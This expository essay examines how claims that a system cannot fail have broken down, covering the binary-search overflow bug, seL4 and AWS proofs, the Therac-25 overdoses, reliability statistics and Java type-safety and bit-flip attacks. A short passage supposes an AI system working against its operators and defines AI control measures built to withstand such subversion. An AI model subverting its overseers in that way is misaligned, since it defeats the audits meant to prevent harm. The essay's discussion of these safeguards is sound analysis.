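# How engineering claims of structural impossibility have failed, and what that implies for AI

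## What it means to say that a system cannot be broken

Engineers describing a system's reliability can report that it has run for a number of years without a certain failure, or they can make an *impossibility claim*, a statement that the system's design rules the failure out rather than just making it rare. Such claims are common in computing, where people have made them about programming languages, isolated networks, encryption protocols and, more recently, the environments in which companies test AI systems.

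A small program shows how much the two statements differ. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. In the 1980s Jon Bentley published a version in the textbook *Programming Pearls*, proved it correct and then tested it. Two decades later, *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported that the program contained a bug, and that Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had carried the same bug for about nine years. To find the middle, the program adds the lowest and highest positions and halves the sum. An ordinary integer in Java cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, about 2.1 billion. If the sum passes that limit, it wraps round to a negative number, and the program looks for an entry at a position that does not exist. This happens only with lists of about a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable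 in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

Twenty years of correct answers were good evidence that the program had not failed, but not that it could handle lists of a billion entries, because nobody had tried one. The proof should have covered those lists, but it was valid only for the whole numbers of arithmetic, which have no maximum. It left out the condition that the sum must fit inside the machine's integer. Bloch's first fix for C and C++ had a similar gap. It relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined, and he corrected it in 2008 after an engineer at Nokia noticed.

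Engineers still want the stronger statement, because a record covers only the inputs and attacks a system has already faced. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to test them all. Testers therefore try only a sample, which leaves out the inputs nobody thought of. Attackers look for those inputs, and next year's attackers may know methods that nobody knows today. Herley (2016) makes the general point in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that an observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. A claim that covers untried inputs and unknown attackers therefore needs support from something other than the record.

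### Four grounds for the claim

Mathematical proof can support such a claim. In *formal verification*, engineers write a precise specification of what a program or design must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program or design meets it. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, explains that tests check some of a system's states and inputs, while a proof covers all of them for a formal model of the system. His example is software at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, that separates the virtual machines of customers who share one physical computer. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reports that its models and proofs total around 260,000 lines. The proofs show, among other things, that an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private data of another unchanged.

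A proof also depends on the program that checks it. A checker or proof system has *soundness* if everything it accepts is true, so a checker that accepted even one proof of a false statement would lack it. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a well-known correctness proof. Its *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges the assumption that the checker handled this proof correctly, but describes a mistake there as unlikely and directs worried readers to the assumptions about hardware and low-level code instead.

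Other claims rest on a design that provides no way for the failure to happen. AWS says of the computers that run customers' virtual machines, "There is no mechanism for any system or person to log in". Even AWS staff with the highest privileges get only a fixed set of logged administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer data. As a result, engineers sometimes cannot debug a fault on the machine where it occurred. Programming languages apply the same idea through *type safety*, which means that a program accepted by the language's checks never treats data of one kind as another. It cannot, for instance, use a customer's age as a memory address. A *sandbox* is an environment that runs untrusted code while limiting what the code can read, change or reach. Web browsers run a page's code in one so that the page cannot open files on the visitor's disk.

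"No path" usually means that competent people looked for one and found none, which is weaker than a proof. AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to review its design, and Liguori reports in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the firm "affirmed our claims". He quotes a narrower statement from NCC Group, which begins "As a matter of design" and says that the reviewers found no gaps. A design review can miss mistakes in how the system was built.

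Physical separation relies less on software. An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside, for example when a factory's control computer has no cable or radio link to the internet. The reasoning is that an attack cannot reach a system without a network connection. This holds as long as the attack has no other way in, such as a memory stick that someone carries inside.

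The last ground is a calculated probability so small that people treat it as zero. US aviation rules require catastrophic failure conditions, which would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane, to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as not anticipated to occur during the total operating life of all airplanes of a type, and gives a matching probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. At one in a billion per hour, the expected number of occurrences of any one such condition would be 0.09.

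A number like this can show that a failure is rare but not that it is impossible, and the FAA does not claim otherwise. The agency generally considers a calculation alone insufficient, expects manufacturers to justify their assumptions and data, and, with narrow exceptions, does not accept that any single failure is that unlikely. The claim of impossibility appears when someone later treats the small probability as zero.

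### The condition inside every guarantee

All four grounds yield a conditional statement, that the property holds if certain assumptions hold. An *assumption* is something that an argument needs to be true but does not establish. Bentley's proof, for example, assumes without stating it that the sum of two positions fits in a machine integer. A *guarantee*, in careful use, is the stated property together with the assumptions under which it holds. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, points out that proofs establish particular properties of a particular model under particular assumptions. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* introduces its list of the programming errors that the proof excludes with "Provided the proof assumptions are true".

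The seL4 developers assume that the hardware behaves as their model predicts, that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (in the version for ARM chips) are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state. They also assume that devices able to write to memory directly are either absent or well behaved. Their proof of confidentiality also depends on the model capturing every channel through which information might leak. They state openly that it does not, because it leaves out timing. The proof therefore doesn't rule out leaks through channels outside the model, such as a program inferring a secret from how long an operation takes.

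A proof remains a valid deduction about its model even when one of the model's assumptions fails in the real system. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, illustrate this with row-hammer attacks, which change a memory cell without writing to it. A typical formal model assumes that only a write to a cell can alter that cell, so an attacker can break into the system without there being any error in the proof. Murray and van Oorschot conclude that a proof alone cannot establish the security of a real system. Böhme agrees that formal claims don't guarantee real-world security, but he is more hopeful about narrowing the gap between model and machine. He thinks each successful attack shows where the two differ, so engineers can correct the model and look for the next discrepancy.

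The conditional statement still has value. Murray and van Oorschot quote a 2009 explanation by Klein that the seL4 proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", which leaves an attacker to look for weaknesses in the assumptions. Reviewers who once had to distrust the whole kernel can instead examine a short list of assumptions.

Two further terms describe where such a list comes from. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security property to hold. Mulligan uses the term for the AWS isolation software itself, which is small. But Saidi says the proof also assumes that the hardware and the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) work correctly, so by the full definition they belong to the base too. The *verification boundary* is the line between the parts covered by a proof and the parts trusted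 without one. At AWS, this boundary falls within the isolation software. Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported in 2026 that the proofs, by then about 330,000 lines, covered the core commands for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility commands and part of the handling of aborted operations. The proofs did not yet cover the management of attached devices or of interrupts, the signals hardware sends when it needs the processor to respond.

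### How the condition gets lost

The AWS proof also shows how a claim changes with its audience. Writing for fellow specialists, Mulligan claimed memory safety and freedom from runtime errors "providing our modelling assumptions are accurate". On the company's technical blog, Saidi mentions both the assumptions and the partial coverage, but only within the descriptions of individual properties, where a hurried reader could miss them. For the general public, Amazon (2025) promised "mathematical certainty" of isolation between customers, and between customers and AWS staff, without stating any conditions. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026) repeated the phrase "mathematically proven isolation" and rated it above anything competing clouds offer, but mentioned neither the assumptions nor the functions the proof does not cover. Even if the proof is faultless,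 someone who read only the news coverage would think AWS's engineers had proved more than they had.

Something similar happened to seL4 on a larger scale. On 19 February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot searched Google for pages that mention seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" or "zero bugs", and found more than 8,300. The count is rough, since it would include pages that deny the description. The project's own explanation of why its proofs don't make seL4 unhackable was easy to find, as the second result for "seL4 proofs". Murray and van Oorschot trace the confusion to the word "secure", which can mean that a system withstands the attacks people actually carry out over some period, every possible attack, or every attack open to an adversary with specified powers. A proof can establish only security against an adversary with specified powers, but non-experts who hear "proved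 secure" tend to think it covers every possible attack.

Understanding the condition also takes more effort than most people will put in. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to teach it. And a user may not realize that the guarantee does not cover their system. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that somebody who has downloaded seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel, because the proofs do not cover every configuration.

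### Accidents and adversaries

An assumption that is reasonable for safety, which concerns accidents, can be useless for security, which concerns adversaries. The FAA's method is about safety, and its definition of an "external event" includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes but explicitly excludes sabotage. A probability per flight hour makes sense for a part that wears out, but not for an attack, because an attacker chooses when to act. In ordinary use, people rarely run a binary search on a billion entries, so failure is very unlikely, but an attacker who controls the length of the list can cause it on the first attempt.

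Security engineers therefore begin with a *threat model*, a description of what they assume an attacker can do. Rescorla and Korver (2003) write in *Security Considerations Guidelines* that a threat model should identify the threats that matter and explicitly put others out of scope. Their threat model for the internet assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network between two computers, and can read, alter and forge messages, but has not taken over either computer. As with seL4, the security claim includes this limit, so a protocol that is secure under these assumptions may offer little help once one of the computers is compromised.

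AI systems can fall on either side of this division, since a model may cause an accident by misreading an instruction or act more like an intruder by working against its operators. *AI control* means measures meant to prevent serious harm from an AI system even if it has harmful aims, such as human audits of its actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore requires these measures to withstand deliberate subversion by the AI. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer might write one for a coding assistant that works only on test data. AISI ties the argument to a particular context of training or deployment, so that assistant's safety case would not cover the same model with access to a bank's live accounts.

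### Four questions to ask of a claim

When a supposedly impossible failure occurs, people tend to conclude either that the original claim was a lie or that guarantees are worthless. Four questions help to find out what actually went wrong:

1. Who claimed what? Because authors often qualify a claim and others repeat it without the qualification, the answer has to come from the original source. A failure that refutes a headline may leave the engineers' own statement standing.
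2. What had they established? The answer may be a theorem about a model, a review of a design, a missing cable or a calculated number.
3. Which assumption failed? It may have been on a published list, or nobody may have noticed that the argument needed it.
4. What remained true? A broken guarantee often still holds under narrower conditions, and those conditions may be all that a given user needs.

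Bentley claimed that his binary search program was correct. He had shown this for whole numbers with no maximum, and had tested the program on lists of sizes common at the time. But he had assumed, without writing it down, that the sum of two list positions always fits in a machine integer, and that assumption failed. The program still works on any list of fewer than about a billion entries.

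## The Therac-25 and very small failure probabilities

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of them died of the overdose or its complications. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, made the machine, and clinics in the United States and Canada had eleven. AECL had put the chance of certain dangerous computer errors at one in 250 million or less, and its staff repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the case from lawsuits and regulators' files, but they could not get detailed information about how AECL developed its software.

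### Software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 could treat shallow tissue with an electron beam, which magnets spread to a safe concentration, or deeper tissue with X-rays made from that beam. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed much of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam might come on while the turntable was in the wrong position, with nothing to weaken or spread it before it reached the patient.

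On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam off unless the equipment was in place. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable. One programmer had written that software over several years, starting from code for an even older machine.

In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The analysts gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Their report justified neither number, but it listed its assumptions: testing had reduced programming errors, software does not wear out, and computer errors come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such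 as alpha particles. Any remaining programming errors were "not included in the analysis". The probabilities therefore seem to cover only hardware failures, although the machine's safety depended mainly on its software.

### Six overdoses

AECL's confidence outlasted several accidents.

| Date | Clinic | Harm to the patient | AECL's response at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the clinic's physicist that the fault he suspected was not possible |
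| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November | Blamed a faulty switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Chronic skin ulcer, later repaired by surgery | Wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Paralysis, then death after five months | Said an overdose was not possible and suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Death after three weeks | Reproduced the fault once the hospital's physicist had explained how |
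| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Death in April 1987 | Found a second software error |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a small switch that detected the turntable's position, so they changed how the machine read its switches and told hospitals that the new design was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet AECL admitted in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably a software error, which the new switch design would not have fixed. They guess that AECL got its figure by multiplying the switch's failure probability by those of other interlocks, a method that again leaves out software.

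The figure then made the next accident harder to recognize. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn, the hospital's staff considered a reaction to chemotherapy and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They also asked AECL, which sent two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the burn and added that there had "apparently" been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later explained that, given an improvement of five orders of magnitude, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

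Investigators found the first software error because Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist at Tyler, worked with the machine's operator until they could reproduce it. They found that it depended on fast typing. AECL's engineers had tested the machine for a day after the first Tyler accident without triggering the error. In both accidents there, the operator had typed "x" for X-rays out of habit and then corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if she finished the correction within that time, one part of the program did not register it. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The radiation overloaded the dose monitors, so in the first accident the screen showed only 6 of 202 units delivered. The operator concluded that the patient had received too little and pressed the key to continue.

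The 1987 accident had a different cause. One routine in the program used a counter that could not hold a number above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. When it did, the program skipped its check of the turntable, and the operator pressed a button at exactly such a moment. Bentley's binary search had the same kind of error, in which a number becomes too large for the space allotted to it.

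The Therac-20 contained the same data-entry error as the machine at Tyler, but it harmed nobody because its protective circuits kept the beam off. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it, then worked normally for months. After the Tyler accidents, he found that the students were triggering the error by editing the treatment settings in unusual ways.

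AECL's analysts may have been right that hardware faults were very unlikely to select the wrong energy. Their mistake was their written assumption that they could leave out remaining software errors. The company's staff later told hospitals that the machine could not overdose anyone, when the analysis had only given a low probability for hardware faults.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

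Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote about physics experiments rather than medical machines, but their formula describes AECL's error well. Let X be the failure and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. A safety analysis gives P(X|A), the probability of failure if the argument is sound. The probability that matters to a patient is P(X), and the two are related by

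P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose an analysis puts the probability of failure at 10⁻⁹, 1 in 1,000 such analyses has a serious flaw, and the probability of failure when the analysis is flawed is 1 in 100. The case where the analysis is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the overall probability of failure, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻² × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵. The total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the stated figure. In their example, Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both the probability of a flaw and the probability of failure given a flaw, and get just over 1 in a million.

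A claim of strict impossibility sets P(X|A) to zero, which removes the formula's first term but leaves the second unchanged. For ordinary risks the correction hardly matters, since adding 10⁻⁵ to a 10% risk gives 10.001%. It matters when the stated probability is much smaller than the chance of a mistake. A flawed argument can generally overstate a danger as easily as understate it, but when the stated probability is already close to zero, almost any value that replaces it will be higher.

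To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. A study of a large database of biomedical research found a raw rate of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, or about one paper in 16,000. Using a statistical model, the study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of flaws could be higher, because many serious errors never lead to a retraction. But biomedical papers are an imperfect guide to safety analyses, and the rate may be lower in physics.

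They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail: its theory may be inadequate, its model may omit something important, or its calculation may contain a mistake. Citing studies that find dose errors in about 1 to 2% of hospital drug administrations, even though a wrong dose can kill, they suggest one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations as a reasonable guess for risk analysts. They count the binary search bug that Bloch reported as a calculation error. Their example of a poor model is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. AECL's fault tree also had a poor model, since it left out programming errors, though its arithmetic may have been perfect.

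Their main application is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some critics feared that it might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. A 2008 safety study by the physicists Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments against this, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. The black hole should evaporate at once. If it did not, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, yet the Earth has survived. If it was stable and neutral, either it would grow too slowly to matter or similar black holes would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

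Ord and colleagues praised this layered structure, but asked how reliable the whole would have to be. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, because the destruction of the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. To stay within that limit, even if only one argument of this quality in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They found no argument for so low a value and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. Their numbers were illustrative, and they did not estimate the probability of disaster itself.

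An older accelerator shows why that last quantity matters. Physicists had argued, in about 30 steps, that the risk of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States destroying the Earth was less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this flaw in the argument and still put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, so its conclusion held.

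The flaw in AECL's argument, by contrast, concerned the main protection between the strong beam and the patient. P(X|not A) therefore depends heavily on what else would prevent the failure if the argument were wrong. Engineers can lower this probability by design, as they did with the fuses that blew in Chicago.

### What testing can show

Testing the finished machine can't fully remove these doubts, because a run of trials without a failure only puts an upper bound on the failure probability. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of approximately 3/n. The clinic at Tyler treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident. If each patient counts as one trial, that record could rule out only overdose rates above about 0.6%, or one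 patient in 170.

The bound also requires the trials to resemble future use. The operator at Tyler became faster with practice, and the error appeared only when someone typed quickly, so treatments from her slower early days would have been little evidence of the risk to later patients. AECL's quality assurance manager once told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant hours of use. If none of those hours had included a dangerous failure, they would have supported a bound of about one failure in 900 hours.

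The standard for airplanes is a failure probability of around 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much testing it would take to support such a figure. If an observer begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and about one chance in 1,000 of another million. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years with one machine or 114 years with 1,000 machines running in parallel. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three times as long. Two NASA researchers, Butler and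 Finelli (1993), also concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods would require impractical amounts of testing, for both ordinary and fault-tolerant software.

Fixing errors as they appear does not remove the problem. Frequent errors show up first, so those that remain are rare and hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failure would give confidence that it had not.

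A good development process is weak evidence too. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n of its past uses, an observer with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, leaving an 8% chance that the next system will miss its target. An observer who starts with strong reasons to trust the system can justify a smaller failure rate, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons, not from the test.

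In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that the basic message of their earlier work still held. Cheap computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulation and the program that judged its results were correct. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while that of the EPR, a newer reactor type proposed for Britain, needed 10⁻⁹. A demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to be shut down.

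### A simple channel beside a complex one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a way to support a lower failure probability than testing alone can. They start from the Sizewell B reactor, which either of two separate systems, or channels, can shut down. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement for this channel alone was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel does much less and uses fixed wiring instead of software.

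Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that engineers cannot assume this for complex channels. Some demands are harder to handle than others, and a demand that causes one team's program to fail is more likely to cause another's to fail.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask something different about the simple channel. Instead of asking how often it fails, they ask for the probability that it contains any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. They call a channel without such faults "perfect", and one simple enough for this to be believable "possibly perfect". Perfection is a property of the whole channel and does not vary from one demand to the next. The complex channel A may fail on a particular demand, but for given values of the two probabilities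 this reveals nothing about whether the simple channel B is perfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect).

The right-hand side is an upper bound because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁵. Engineers can estimate A's failure rate by realistic random testing, which is feasible down to about 10⁻⁴. To estimate the chance that B is imperfect, they would rely on B's simplicity, tests without failures and formal verification.

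This independence holds when the two probabilities are known. In practice assessors have to estimate both, and the same doubt can affect both estimates. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood what the reactor needs, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume the system is certain to fail if such a fault exists. The bound becomes approximately C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect). With C at 10⁻⁵ and the numbers above, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸ but only roughly halve the total, because C would still be 10⁻⁵.

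An incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows that a second channel can be present and still not help. Two engines stopped over Europe because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could give a warning, but the warning computer ignored that warning unless both main fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

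The repaired Therac-25 similarly combined complex software with simple backups. After the second Yakima accident, the FDA decided that software alone could not make the machine safe. AECL added a circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse, and another that prevented treatment when the turntable was in the wrong position. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote afterwards that the agency could not be certain every software problem was gone, but was confident that the new features would prevent a catastrophe. Nobody calculated a probability for this, but the claim no longer depended on faultless software. In *The Therac-25* (2017), however, Leveson observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them, so a single cause can again make both the main system and its backup fail.

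### Are these numbers just guesses?

P(not A) is hard to know, and P(X|not A) is harder. The value of 1 in 100 in the worked example was not based on data. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are unlikely in practice, and Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection. It would be a mistake to replace a stated 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁵ as though someone had measured the second number.

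But leaving the term out is also a guess, because it sets the value to zero. If failure has a 1 in 100 chance when the argument is flawed, the stated total of about 10⁻⁹ can hold only if fewer than one such argument in ten million is flawed. No field has a record that could support such a claim, so the stated figure is unjustified even though nobody knows what should replace it. Ord and colleagues apply the same test to their own reasoning. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should accept 10⁻⁹, the remaining 10% chance of their revised value, 10⁻⁶, would raise the overall estimate to about 10⁻⁷.

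Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect regard putting probabilities on design faults as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. AECL's analysis after the accidents gives this view some support. It applied one generic failure rate to every kind of software error, which Leveson and Turner compare to giving every possible fault in a car the same rate. The useful part of the analysis was an outside consultant's inspection of the code. The consultant found no errors in two functions, beam spreading and energy selection, but could not give high confidence in them either. AECL therefore fitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer, a decision that required judging that the software might be wrong but not estimating how likely that was.

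Others think that the doubt should be stated openly as a probability. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues for treating confidence formally, because certainty about a safety claim is rarely possible and expert judgement will therefore remain part of the case. British assessors already make a rough allowance for doubt. According to Littlewood and Rushby, they commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, regardless of the calculated figure, because some doubt about the basic assumptions always remains.

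Littlewood and Strigini consider a single limit for all systems absurd, since engineers can gather much stronger evidence about a reactor protection system of a few lines of code than about an air traffic control network. They would prefer better data, and they say it would help to turn the guess into an estimate if we knew how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. As of 2011, nobody was collecting that statistic.

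## Java's type safety

Littlewood and Strigini wanted to know how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Java shows why that would be hard to count. From the late 1990s, researchers proved several models of Java's type system sound. In 2016, two other researchers showed that the real language had been unsound for twelve years, but this did not refute any of the proofs, which were about the models.

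Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995 as part of HotJava, a web browser that could download small programs called applets and run them inside a page. Opening a page could run a stranger's code. An operating system normally separates programs by giving each its own area of memory, and the processor blocks access to the rest. Java ran applets in the same memory as trusted code and relied on type checking to keep them apart. *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) explains that this made Java easy to build into other software. It also made Java faster, because the processor did not have to switch between memory areas whenever an applet called trusted code.

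A type determines what a program may do with a piece of data. The browser's security manager, an object that controlled whether an applet could open files, depended on Java's type system to keep its settings private. If an applet could treat the same memory as an object of another type, with public settings, it could give itself permission to read the visitor's files.

Java's compiler translates a program into bytecode, a set of instructions run by software called the Java virtual machine (JVM). A browser cannot determine which compiler produced an applet, or whether an attacker wrote the bytecode by hand. Type safety therefore depends on the verifier, the part of the JVM that checks the types again on the visitor's computer before the applet runs.

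In Sun's white paper, *The Java Language Environment*, Gosling and McGilton (1995) promised applications that "can't be invaded from outside" and wrote that there was "no way" for a downloaded class (the definition of a type of object) to pass itself off as a built-in one. McManis (1995), who worked at Sun, was more careful. When someone on a mailing list asked whether it was impossible to write malicious code in Java, he replied, "We think so, for some definition of 'malicious'". He added that an applet could certainly show a rude picture, and suggested that the questioner ask a trusted expert to examine the source code.

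### Type-safe, not type-safe, probably

Sun had no proof that Java's type system was sound, and Dean and colleagues pointed out that nobody had written a formal description of it. They also found a way to defeat the type system. A Java program loads its classes as it runs, using components called class loaders, and a flaw in the verifier let an applet create its own class loader. That loader could give two parts of a program different classes under the same name, so that one part created an object and the other treated it as belonging to a different class.

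Saraswat (1997), in *Java is not type-safe*, traced the problem to the design of the JVM. According to Java's specification, two classes with the same name are different types if different loaders defined them. But the JVM compared only the names when it linked one class to another. Saraswat confirmed on a then-current version of Sun's software that a program could read another object's private data or crash the JVM.

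He did not show that an applet could do this in a browser. HotJava's loaders appeared to avoid the problem if the core classes on the user's disk referred only to other core classes, but a user could never be completely certain of this. He proposed that the JVM compare the actual types when it links classes, which would not slow the program afterwards. According to the programming site Artima, the second edition of the JVM specification added rules called loading constraints to deal with the problem.

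*Java is Type Safe*, by Drossopoulou and Eisenbach, seems to contradict Saraswat, although its full title ends with "Probably". They proved by hand that, for a subset of Java, evaluating an expression gives a value compatible with its type unless the program raises an exception, which is Java's way of signalling an error. The subset included classes, inheritance, arrays and *null*, a value that marks the absence of an object. But every class name in their model had only one definition, so Saraswat's problem could not arise. Both papers could be right, because Saraswat's was about the whole running system and theirs covered only part of the language.

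Other researchers then checked the reasoning by computer. Syme (1997), in *Proving Java type soundness*, produced a machine-checked version of the proof and corrected significant details. *Javaℓight is Type-Safe — Definitely* (Nipkow and von Oheimb, 1998) reports that Syme uncovered two significant mistakes. It also gives a machine-checked proof for a similar subset of Java, which left out packages, concurrency and constructors, among other features. Machine checking removed the doubt about the reasoning, but it could not show that the subset behaved like the full language.

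### One flipped bit

These proofs also depend on the computer carrying out its instructions correctly. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a memory chip, so that a program reads back a different value from the one it stored. The verifier cannot catch this, because it finishes before the program starts.

Govindavajhala and Appel (2003), in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, tested whether an attacker could exploit memory errors. They wrote a program that obeyed all of Java's type rules, and so passed the verifier, but arranged its data so that a flipped bit was likely to break those rules. They ran it on IBM's and Sun's commercial virtual machines. In some experiments they flipped bits with separate software, and in others they opened the computer and heated the memory chips to 80–100 °C with a 50-watt lamp.

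On IBM's virtual machine, about 70% of single-bit errors in the program's data space would let the program take complete control of the virtual machine. Errors elsewhere in memory were less useful to an attacker. When the software flipped random bits anywhere in a computer with 128 megabytes of memory, the program took over IBM's virtual machine in 998 of 3,032 trials (33%) and Sun's in 112 of 292 (38%).

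An error might also crash the machine before the attack succeeded. Suppose each error gives the attacker control with probability p, causes a crash with probability q and otherwise changes nothing that matters. The attacker may succeed on the first error, or on the second if the first did nothing, and so on. The total chance of success before a crash is

p + (1 − p − q)p + (1 − p − q)²p + … = p/(p + q).

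For IBM's virtual machine, p was 0.33 and q was 0.13, which gives a success rate of about 71%. The program succeeded at roughly that rate in about 15 attempts with the lamp.

These numbers are high because the attacker chose the program. Govindavajhala and Appel cite an earlier study of ssh, a common tool for logging in to remote computers, in which a random error in ssh's code had about a 0.1% chance of compromising security.

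In 2003 the attack was still hard to carry out. Using the lamp required access to the inside of the computer, and a desktop machine might go several months without a natural error. An attacker could compensate by running the program on many computers. If 1,000 computers ran it and each had one error every 100 days, there would be about ten errors a day. If one in three errors led to a successful attack, the attacker would take over about three computers a day. The row-hammer attacks described above later made it possible to cause such errors from software, without heating the hardware or waiting for a natural error.

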